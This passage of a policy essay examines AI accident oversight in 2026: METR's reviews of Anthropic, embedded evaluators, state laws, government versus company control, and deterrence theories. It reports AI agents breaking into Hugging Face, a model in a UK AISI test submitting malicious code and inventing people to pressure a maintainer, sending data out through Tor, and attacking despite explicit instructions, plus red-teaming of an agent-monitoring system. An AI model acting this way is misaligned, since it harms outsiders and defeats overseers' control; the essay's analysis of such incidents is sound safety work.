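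Dates alone cannot show what prompted a revision, because developers now revise their policies so often. Anthropic issued four more versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Suppose that competitors make important launches at random, twice a month on average. The chance of at least one launch in the month before a given revision is then 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. The chance that all five of Anthropic's revisions from February to July would follow such a launch within a month is about 48 per cent, even if Anthropic ignored its rivals. The same reasoning applies to safety incidents in a year when there are many. Researchers would therefore have to compare what each revision changed and what reasons the company gave, across many revisions and several companies. The two cases here suggest that developers respond to both incidents and competitors, but do not show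 which has more influence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models with access to an organization's systems from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to the recent break-ins. This suggests that Anthropic does not explain away every near-accident.

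METR then reviewed the argument behind the new estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was light because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

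A model's limited capability is a good reason to think it is safe today, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased successor to Mythos 5.

In November METR published a second review, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, but it gave METR a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

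Speeds of 1.97 and 2 are practically the same, but only 2 crosses the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic did not hide its uncertainty from METR, but it gave the public a more reassuring version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since helping rivals speed up could make the race more dangerous. But the redaction also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion and other developers from learning from the evidence.

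### Employees who speak up

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. They therefore seem to disagree less about the eventual danger than about whether Anthropic is responding to it properly.

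David Robinson objected to OpenAI's trial-and-error releases, and the company replied that it slows down when necessary. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply, but the weeks of missed warnings before the break-in support Robinson's objection.

Former employees no longer have to fear a manager's displeasure, but they usually still have to keep the company's secrets, so their public criticism tends to be general and hard to check. The emails two OpenAI employees sent executives before the break-in are better evidence because they described a specific weakness at a specific time and reporters could read the replies.

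If safety-minded staff leave, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued they should in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), fewer people will be left inside to object to the next decision. To help those who stay, Barkett and colleagues suggest requiring companies to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that wants to launch the product. The record would also protect managers from unfair blame later by showing what they knew and why they went ahead.

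### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun to give six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement and compares it to having resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

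These arrangements deal with blame better than with secrecy. An evaluator's promotion does not depend on the manager whose mistake she has found. Evaluators can also look for faults before an accident. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR has the right to disclose when a redaction affects its conclusions, so readers can know that something important is missing, but they still cannot judge it for themselves.

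Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, whereas these evaluators need the company's permission. A company could decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report, and an evaluator that knew this might soften its findings. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that this has not happened.

The companies also rely on many of the same people. If METR's methods miss a danger, both Anthropic and OpenAI may miss it too, which would be a common-mode failure in oversight. METR can also have security lapses. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Using several evaluators with different methods would reduce the risk of a shared failure, but would give more people access to each company's secrets.

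### What state laws add

Several American states have made some safety measures compulsory for large AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the reporting rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

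Compulsory reporting can make concealing an incident more expensive than admitting it. A company that breaks New York's rules risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, but that is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. A manager worried about a lawsuit or a stock market listing might still prefer to say nothing. California's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than the fine, because it makes incidents harder to keep hidden.

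Neither deadline helps with an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic could not have reported its January break-in within 15 days because it did not discover the break-in until August. A strict reporting law could even discourage companies from searching old records, unless the law also requires them to search. Aviation's confidential reporting system partly avoids this problem by giving people a reason to report their own errors.

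The duty to publish a framework has a similar weakness, since the developer writes it. Calvin complains that Anthropic created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this too as necessary flexibility. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened while developers were testing their models, so a framework without binding rules for internal work doesn't cover an important part of the danger.

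Illinois's audits come closest to the accident board that Barkett and colleagues want, because they do not require the developer's invitation. Their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on what the auditors may see and publish. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to offend it. Barkett and colleagues want someone other than the developer to fund evaluators, and want evaluators to have access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. Without such access, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its written procedures without learning that an employee had warned against a test.

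## Would governments handle dangerous AI more safely than companies?

Most outside review of AI developers depends on the developers inviting it, or on laws that have barely taken effect. A government that ran the most dangerous AI work itself, or took direct charge of such work at a company, could review it without being invited. It would also become responsible for preventing accidents, and the history of nuclear weapons gives reasons both to trust a government with that responsibility and to worry.

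### What a government could do better

A state project would have nothing to sell, so nobody would rush its tests to meet a launch date or protect a stock market listing. Governments vet people before giving them access to secrets, which should make it harder for a thief or a disloyal employee to steal a model's weights. They have also handled nuclear weapons for eight decades without an accidental nuclear explosion.

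A government would also count more of the damage from a disaster than a company would. In the earlier invented example, a $200 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. A company with only $10 billion to lose would decline it. A government that counted all the damage to its own country would pay for it if at least a fifth of the damage fell at home. If nine tenths fell abroad, the precaution would be worth only $100 million to that government, which would decline it too.

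Organization theorists would reply that no official personally suffers such a loss. The people who run a state project have budgets, promotions and a mission to protect, and agencies compete with one another. The Strategic Air Command kept an armed bomber over Thule partly because it wanted confirmation from a source it controlled.

Competition between countries could also replace competition between companies. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ still set at 1, three companies that each consider a rival's success half as bad as a disaster face a 33 per cent chance of disaster. Two governments that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster face a 50 per cent chance. Having fewer teams lowers the risk, but here the greater hostility raises it by more.

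Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China is already lowering safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the limits on deaths from nuclear power proposed by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had earlier worked on the atomic bomb. But Starr's limits were for civilian reactors. The armed forces of the same era were flying hydrogen bombs over Greenland, so the Cold War is a mixed example of caution.

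Security clearances also have a drawback, because they help to identify people who will keep secrets but not people who will notice a fault and report it. David Robinson could resign from OpenAI and publish his criticisms in an essay, whereas an employee of a classified project might go to prison for publishing a similar one.

### Who would check a state project?

Sagan thought that military organizations, because of their routines and narrow interests, would cause accidents and failures of deterrence unless civilians kept strong checks on them. He expected many new nuclear states to lack such checks. The RAND analysts had provided such a check because they had expertise and access to senior leaders.

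It is hard to see which outsiders would find the flaws in a state AI project. A president could overrule its managers but would not find a flaw in a training run. Legislators can demand documents, but few have staff who can interpret them. Most people with the right expertise work for AI developers, and if the government absorbed the leading developer, many of its best-informed potential critics would become its employees. Evaluators such as METR would need the government's permission, just as they now need a company's.

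Civilian control would not be enough to ensure safety. NASA was a civilian agency when it launched *Challenger*. The Atomic Energy Commission was also a civilian agency, and it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better precedent. Congress created it in 1988 to review safety at the plants that make American nuclear weapons. Its engineers can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer, but they cannot order changes. A similar board for AI might need the power to halt work, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within three days of re-establishing contact.

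### Accidents that begin with a contract

Inspectors may also arrive after a contractor has made the most dangerous choices. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) argues that software often contributes to military accidents in this way. He thinks normal accident theory and high reliability theory both concentrate too much on what happens once a system is in service. His alternative, software development lifecycle theory, starts when the military orders the software.

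The American armed forces have usually bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it near the end. The programmers therefore have little chance to learn how people will use the system. By the time testers find a fault, such as a confusing display, it is expensive to fix and may stay in place. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety are made at the earliest stage of design.

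On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, and they had about four minutes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shooting does not mention RCA.

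During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot air defence system's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane. Exercises had already revealed that the system had trouble telling friend from foe, and a Pentagon advisory panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Ding attributes this to the contractor, Raytheon, waiting until the design was nearly complete to seek feedback from users.

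The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. In backup mode, its navigation system let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. It dismissed the ship's top officers but kept the contractor, Northrop Grumman.

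Ding's fourth case is a success. In August 2021 the American military and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul. The flights were planned with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with frequent advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

### How well the cases support Ding

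Ding accepts that his cases also contain evidence for the two older theories. He looks for accidents that arose from a known fault that did not make the system more complex and that training could not have overcome, because only his theory explains those. He also claims to explain conditions that the other theories take as given, such as why a navy has such a complicated steering system.

The Patriot's trouble with identification comes closest to passing his test. The *Vincennes* case is also strong, because Jaffe had asked for the missing indicator years earlier. Congress's auditors based their criticism of Aegis testing on interviews that ended in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot explain it.

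However, Ding writes that military software typically followed the waterfall method. That presumably includes many systems that never had a serious accident, so the method cannot by itself explain why these systems did. Perrow could also point to unforeseen interactions. For example, the Aegis computer may have reassigned the airliner's tracking number to an American jet, so the crew asked about one aircraft and received data about another. On the *McCain*, the crew on watch were exhausted and poorly trained, which fits high reliability theory.

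The Kabul airlift is a weak comparison because planning software is very different from a weapon, and one 17-day operation cannot establish a safety record. Ding acknowledges this and doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command systems. His cases show convincingly that early choices can make users more likely to fail, but they don't show what share of accidents those choices cause.

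The investigations of the *McCain* collision give some support to Sagan's argument for outside checks. The Navy initially blamed the crew, while the National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding observes that military boards of inquiry usually consist of officers who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

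A government that buys AI from a company is in a similar position to the Navy with Aegis, because the developer has already made most of the important choices during training. Ding's remedy is short cycles with early feedback, so that users can find faults in rehearsals before a system enters service. Robinson criticized OpenAI's iterative deployment, which may sound similar, for finding faults after release.

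### A government test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that tests models for dangerous abilities, so it is a favourable case for government. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds.

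In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. Nine of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. On 28 July its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

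AISI published its account on 4 August. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body, helped with this work.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated the moment before the attack with a simulated internet and changed what the model knew. Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial after AISI added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. When AISI also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still did so in 3 of 25 trials. Clearer limits might therefore have prevented much of the harm AISI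 risked, but could not have replaced containment.

Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressed the need for a conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Its later *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside AISI's own findings, examined what the model's unsanctioned actions revealed about its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. Anthropic and AISI had let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts, and AISI was also giving METR access for an independent review.

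Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that both the company and government incidents involved a failure to monitor the agents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment reasonable practice, but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring.

AISI, a public body with no product to sell, made much the same mistake as the companies. It responded faster than OpenAI had, without waiting for a victim to complain. But AISI had little to lose by stopping a test, and its purpose is to tell people about dangerous behaviour. Neither would be true of a secret military project.

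### The school at Minab

The American military has been much slower to explain a disaster in which AI may have played a part. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military was using Maven, a Palantir system. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines intelligence from many sources and suggests how to strike a target.

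Press accounts disagree about Maven's role. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed several preventable failures, including overreliance on the system. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that other sources told CNN that officials had ignored built-in warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency". EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

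These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can make the final decision and still trust a computer's suggestion too much. Anthropic's Claude was part of the targeting system, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what role it played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). A supplier cannot easily learn from an accident if it can't see how a government uses its model.

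An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. Investigators submitted their findings to the responsible command in April, according to the television station KEYT. Its official source attributed the delay to failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

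### Companies and governments compared

| | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives** | Sales and competition; losses limited to what the company owns | No sales, but rivalry between countries and agencies |
| **Secrecy** | Trade secrets, though staff can resign and criticise in general terms | Civilian bodies can be open; classified projects can threaten critics with prison |
| **Outside review** | Mostly by invitation, with some new legal duties | Legislatures and inspectors have legal powers, but may lack expertise or wait months for answers |
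| **Ability to stop** | Can stop their own work but may lose their lead | Can stop their own work and order companies to stop, but may be unwilling to fall behind a hostile country |

Governments' clearest advantage is their power to make every company within their borders stop work at the same time. They can use that power without running AI projects themselves. A government that runs its own project has a reason to excuse its failures, and no regulator above it can impose a fine that the project's managers would fear.

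However, governments do not automatically gain expertise or access by staying outside. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI currently has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

The evidence for comparing governments with companies is thin. No government has publicly shown how it would train and run its own frontier model, so the comparison has to rely on AISI's tests and the Pentagon's use of Maven as substitutes. Ding studied only American cases because he could reach the people and archives involved. Classification also hides both failures and successful repairs.

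The gap is widest for China. Outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of AISI's report to show how an agency or developer there responded when an AI agent exceeded its limits. They cannot tell whether the lack of reports reflects good control, poor detection or secrecy. Nor is Chinese AI simply a state project, since its best-known developers, such as Alibaba and Moonshot, are companies.

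## Which assumptions do national-security analysts bring to AI?

Governments take much of their advice about dangerous AI from think tanks, and several of the authors come from nuclear or defence policy. Few of them discuss Waltz and Sagan. But anyone who advises a government on AI accidents has to assume something about the matters the two men disputed, and four questions help to identify those assumptions:

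1. Does the author treat a developer or a state as a single actor, or as an organization whose parts may know and want different things?
2. What does the author expect to prevent an accident?
3. What evidence does the author use?
4. What remedy does the author recommend?

Some authors state their assumptions openly, while others leave readers to infer them from the advice. For example, an author who recommends threatening a state over its AI project probably assumes that the state's leaders control the project.

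### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies nuclear deterrence to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that states have a motive to stop a rival's project, because a rival that built superintelligence first could dominate them, and one that lost control of it would endanger them all. States could secretly spoil the AI's training, hack the project's computers or bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to get far ahead. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

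Waltz's account of nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable to one. MAIM also relies on preventive attack, which Sagan saw as a threat to stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to guard their model weights better against theft, and some of the same precautions would keep saboteurs out.

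Hendrycks and colleagues are far more pessimistic than Waltz about whether states can control their own projects. They think people who let AI systems take over AI research at full speed would very probably lose control. They also fear that leaders afraid of falling behind might accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Calculations put the risk below that limit, and the test went ahead.

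The comparison assumes that leaders know roughly what risk they are taking. Compton's colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate their risk, but AI developers cannot yet calculate the risk from their models. A president who thinks he is accepting a 1 per cent risk may be accepting a 20 per cent risk. Threatening him with sabotage may not help, because he already believes he is being careful.

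Hendrycks and colleagues discuss organizations mainly in connection with the AI systems. They compare controlling a large population of AI systems that do research to steering an institution that can drift from its mission. They pay less attention to the human institution in charge of those systems. In their account of deterrence, "a state" notices a threat, weighs it and holds back. They leave unstated the assumptions that staff report honestly to the leaders and that an order to stop reaches the people running the computers.

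In the analysts' defence, a deliberate bid for dominance would need enormous numbers of chips and probably a decision at the top. A threat can influence that decision even if the organization below is poorly coordinated. Deterrence works less well against another danger they describe, in which people gradually hand control to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". This resembles the normalization of deviance, and a rival can hardly deter it because no one ever decides to give up control.

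### What can a rival see?

MAIM also requires states to know a good deal about each other's projects. In a 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman doubts that they will. Even after American aircraft collected radioactive material from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, some senior officials refused to believe that the Soviets had a bomb. Rehman expects no such physical evidence when somebody first builds a superintelligence.

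Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They call monitoring rival projects a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no final solution, and recommend making data centres more transparent. They also note that a satellite could easily spot a giant government AI project. But a satellite that can detect a data centre can't show what the models inside it can do.

Suppose 1 in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance. A rival's intelligence service recognises 90 per cent of these bids, but also mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, it would identify 18 bids and wrongly suspect 49 ordinary projects. If the rival sabotaged every project it suspected, nearly three quarters of its targets would be harmless, and their owners might retaliate.

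Sabotage could also make a project more dangerous. Rehman worries that corrupted data or false signals could damage the features that keep a superintelligent system aligned with its operators' intentions. He is writing about AI connected to nuclear forces, but the same might happen to a training run. An attack meant to stop a rival's model could leave it working but no longer following its operators' instructions. The attack, intended as a safeguard, would then have created a new hazard, as the armed bomber over Thule did.

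Researchers at RAND, the institute whose analysts once criticised the bomber bases, raise two more doubts, though they do not direct them at MAIM by name. The first is that states may struggle to identify the source of an incident. Jackson (2026) reports in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that this difficulty has often kept players from acting in RAND's simulated AI crises. If a state mistakes sabotage for a software fault, the sabotage will not deter it, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it may retaliate against an innocent rival.

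The second doubt is about how much a state gains by finishing first. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also of RAND, proposed a "Rideout" strategy in April 2026, partly because the benefits of very advanced AI may arrive slowly or unevenly. A state that can tolerate coming second has less reason to race or to attack the leader. This is a good answer if the winner's lead is modest, but not if superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, which is the case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. For simplicity, Brian Jackson sets aside the possibility that rivals would act as "spoilers" and try to deny the winner its gains.

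### Accidents that threats cannot prevent

Seven years before MAIM, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, pointed out that deterrence is a strategy for reducing "attacks, not accidents". He was writing in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Hendrycks and colleagues quote another of his lines, that "superiority is not synonymous with security", as a warning about the race for superintelligence, though Danzig was addressing the American military about AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

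Danzig openly states his main assumption, that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. His reasons are close to Perrow's, since he expects accidents from complex, opaque and new technologies that interact with one another. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, but says nobody can reliably estimate the risks. According to Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he took the safeguards on nuclear weapons as his model but thought AI would be harder to control. He also expected little from keeping a person in charge of the final decision, because by then it is probably too late to correct the machine.

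Danzig therefore wanted the military to design systems that fail less harmfully and to devote more of its effort to preparing for accidents. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their technology through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. This advice makes sense only to someone who worries about accidents, because a virus that an opponent releases by accident can still harm Americans.

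Sagan had made a similar suggestion about new nuclear states. He thought the United States might share safer weapon designs with them and help them secure their storage sites better. But he expected both sides to resist a related policy, helping those states protect their forces from attack. Washington would fear seeming to approve of the spread of nuclear weapons, and the other states' officers would fear exposing their weaknesses. American and Chinese officials could have similar fears about cooperating on AI.

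Danzig assumed that other countries would probably have lower safety standards than the United States and spend less on meeting them. That may be true, but Sagan found much of his evidence of poor control in American forces. Most of the AI incidents that outsiders can study also happened at American companies, so they can't be used to rank countries.

### RAND plans for failure

RAND's later work turns Danzig's general advice into emergency planning. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that developers and governments had no common way to recognise a loss of control. Developers did most of the testing themselves, and models could behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. There was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

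Somani and colleagues recommend agreed warning signs, regular exercises, compulsory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and strong safety cultures at developers. This advice suggests that they see developers as organizations that may miss a warning or fail to pass it on, but that can improve with practice. That is close to the Berkeley researchers' view. A year later, OpenAI's staff saw warnings about their agents and had no good rule for what to do next, which supports Somani and colleagues' diagnosis but does not show that exercises would have been enough.

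Jackson draws explicitly on Perrow to argue that AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already complex, so people should "assume a future of inevitable normal AI accidents". He slightly adapts Perrow's theory, in which several parts fail together in an unexpected way. Jackson thinks an AI system may cause failures elsewhere while following instructions that seemed clear.

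Jackson wants society to limit how far such accidents spread. Companies could restrict what an agent may do and how fast. Power grid operators could keep a way to run the grid without AI, and data centre operators could learn to shut down one customer's system without switching off the whole building. He cites the security company CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed Windows computers around the world and cost about $13 billion. Engineers had to repair the affected machines by hand.

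Jackson also recommends looser coupling, or keeping AI out of systems where tight coupling is unavoidable. This comes close to Perrow's policy of restricting a dangerous technology. But Jackson concedes that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on speed and tight coupling, and he proposes resilience as a way to cope with them.

He combines his theory of accidents with a much simpler model of competition as a race between firms and nations. A country that suffers less from AI accidents may overtake one that developed the technology first. In his example, the runner-up's costs are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. How much this helps depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion of benefits a year, and the runner-up starts five years late.

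| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | Time the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 billion | $2 billion | $6.9 billion | About 2 years |
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | 400 years |

Resilience therefore changes who wins only if accidents wipe out most of the gains from AI. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage, and it may still be worth having for its own sake. The accidents he calls inevitable are ones that a country can survive. He deliberately leaves out accidents large enough to threaten humanity, since no country could plan on recovering from them.

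### The same theory, opposite advice

Perrow thought some technologies were too dangerous to keep. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), by a writer on the history of hacking, draws nearly the opposite lesson from his work. It calls the Hugging Face break-in a normal accident and argues that we should expect and even "welcome" such events, because they reveal weaknesses while the damage is still small.

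The main evidence is the Morris worm. In November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in its code made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who mostly did not know one another worked out a defence overnight. The scare led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. The commentary recommends similar teams for AI agents and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

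Perrow considered the possibility that society might choose to accept an accident rather than redesign a technology, which is why he would have kept air travel and chemical plants. The same commentary is wrong to say he overlooked this. The disagreement is over whether frontier AI belongs with air travel or with nuclear weapons. The Morris worm cannot settle that, because it could never have done nearly as much harm as people fear from advanced AI.

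As a rough calculation, suppose a small accident costs $10 million and a later catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The accident is worth welcoming if its lessons lower the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, which seems quite possible. But if 1 in 1,000 such accidents grows into the catastrophe itself, the expected cost rises by $100 million, and the lessons have to be 11 times as valuable. The advice of the Foundation for American Innovation therefore depends on small accidents not growing into catastrophes.

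It also depends on a fast response. The commentary admits that CERT took years to build and much of the world still had no such team when the Melissa virus spread in 1999. It concludes that we do not have that long to prepare for AI.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that an AI disaster could set the technology back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy. Three Mile Island also inspired Perrow's theory, but he wanted society to give up nuclear power, whereas CNAS treats its decline as a loss that should not be repeated with AI. CNAS could accept everything Perrow wrote about how the accident happened and still disagree with him about nuclear power, because his theory does not determine how much a technology is worth.

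### Who should have stopped the agents?

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* treats companies mainly as single actors with the wrong incentives. It argues that they lack both the expertise and the commercial reasons to manage risks to the nation. It examines the government more closely as an organization, and recommends an interagency working group, emergency drills and a review after each incident.

In *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (27 July 2026), written after the Hugging Face break-in, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, also of CNAS, blame the race between developers. They also suspect that developers monitor their models too poorly to know how often the models misbehave. Companies are under more pressure to admit an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. Scanlon and Egan therefore want compulsory reporting that covers unreleased models, and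 government oversight of those models.

They also want more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main technical body for testing AI. It gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart, and several think tanks have recommended between $59 million and $100 million. More funding is a practical answer to the objection that governments lack the expertise to check developers, but it would not be enough by itself, since the British institute also lost control of agents during a test.

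Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, attributes such accidents to human decisions. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), she points out that someone at OpenAI reduced the safety limits, someone designed the test environment, and someone gave the agents the tool they used to reach the internet. She calls each of these decisions "reviewable and preventable" and wants stronger federal oversight.

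Siskind is right that a company should not describe its choices as a force of nature. But each choice could have looked reasonable to the person who made it, and the danger came from combining them. A reviewer would have had to see all of them together and know how the agents might exploit them. Her argument is stronger for the weeks after the first warning, when staff knew something was wrong and could have stopped the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation better explains why OpenAI's designers failed to foresee the accident, while Siskind gives more weight to the company's responsibility for letting it happen.

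### Lessons from people who study nuclear weapons

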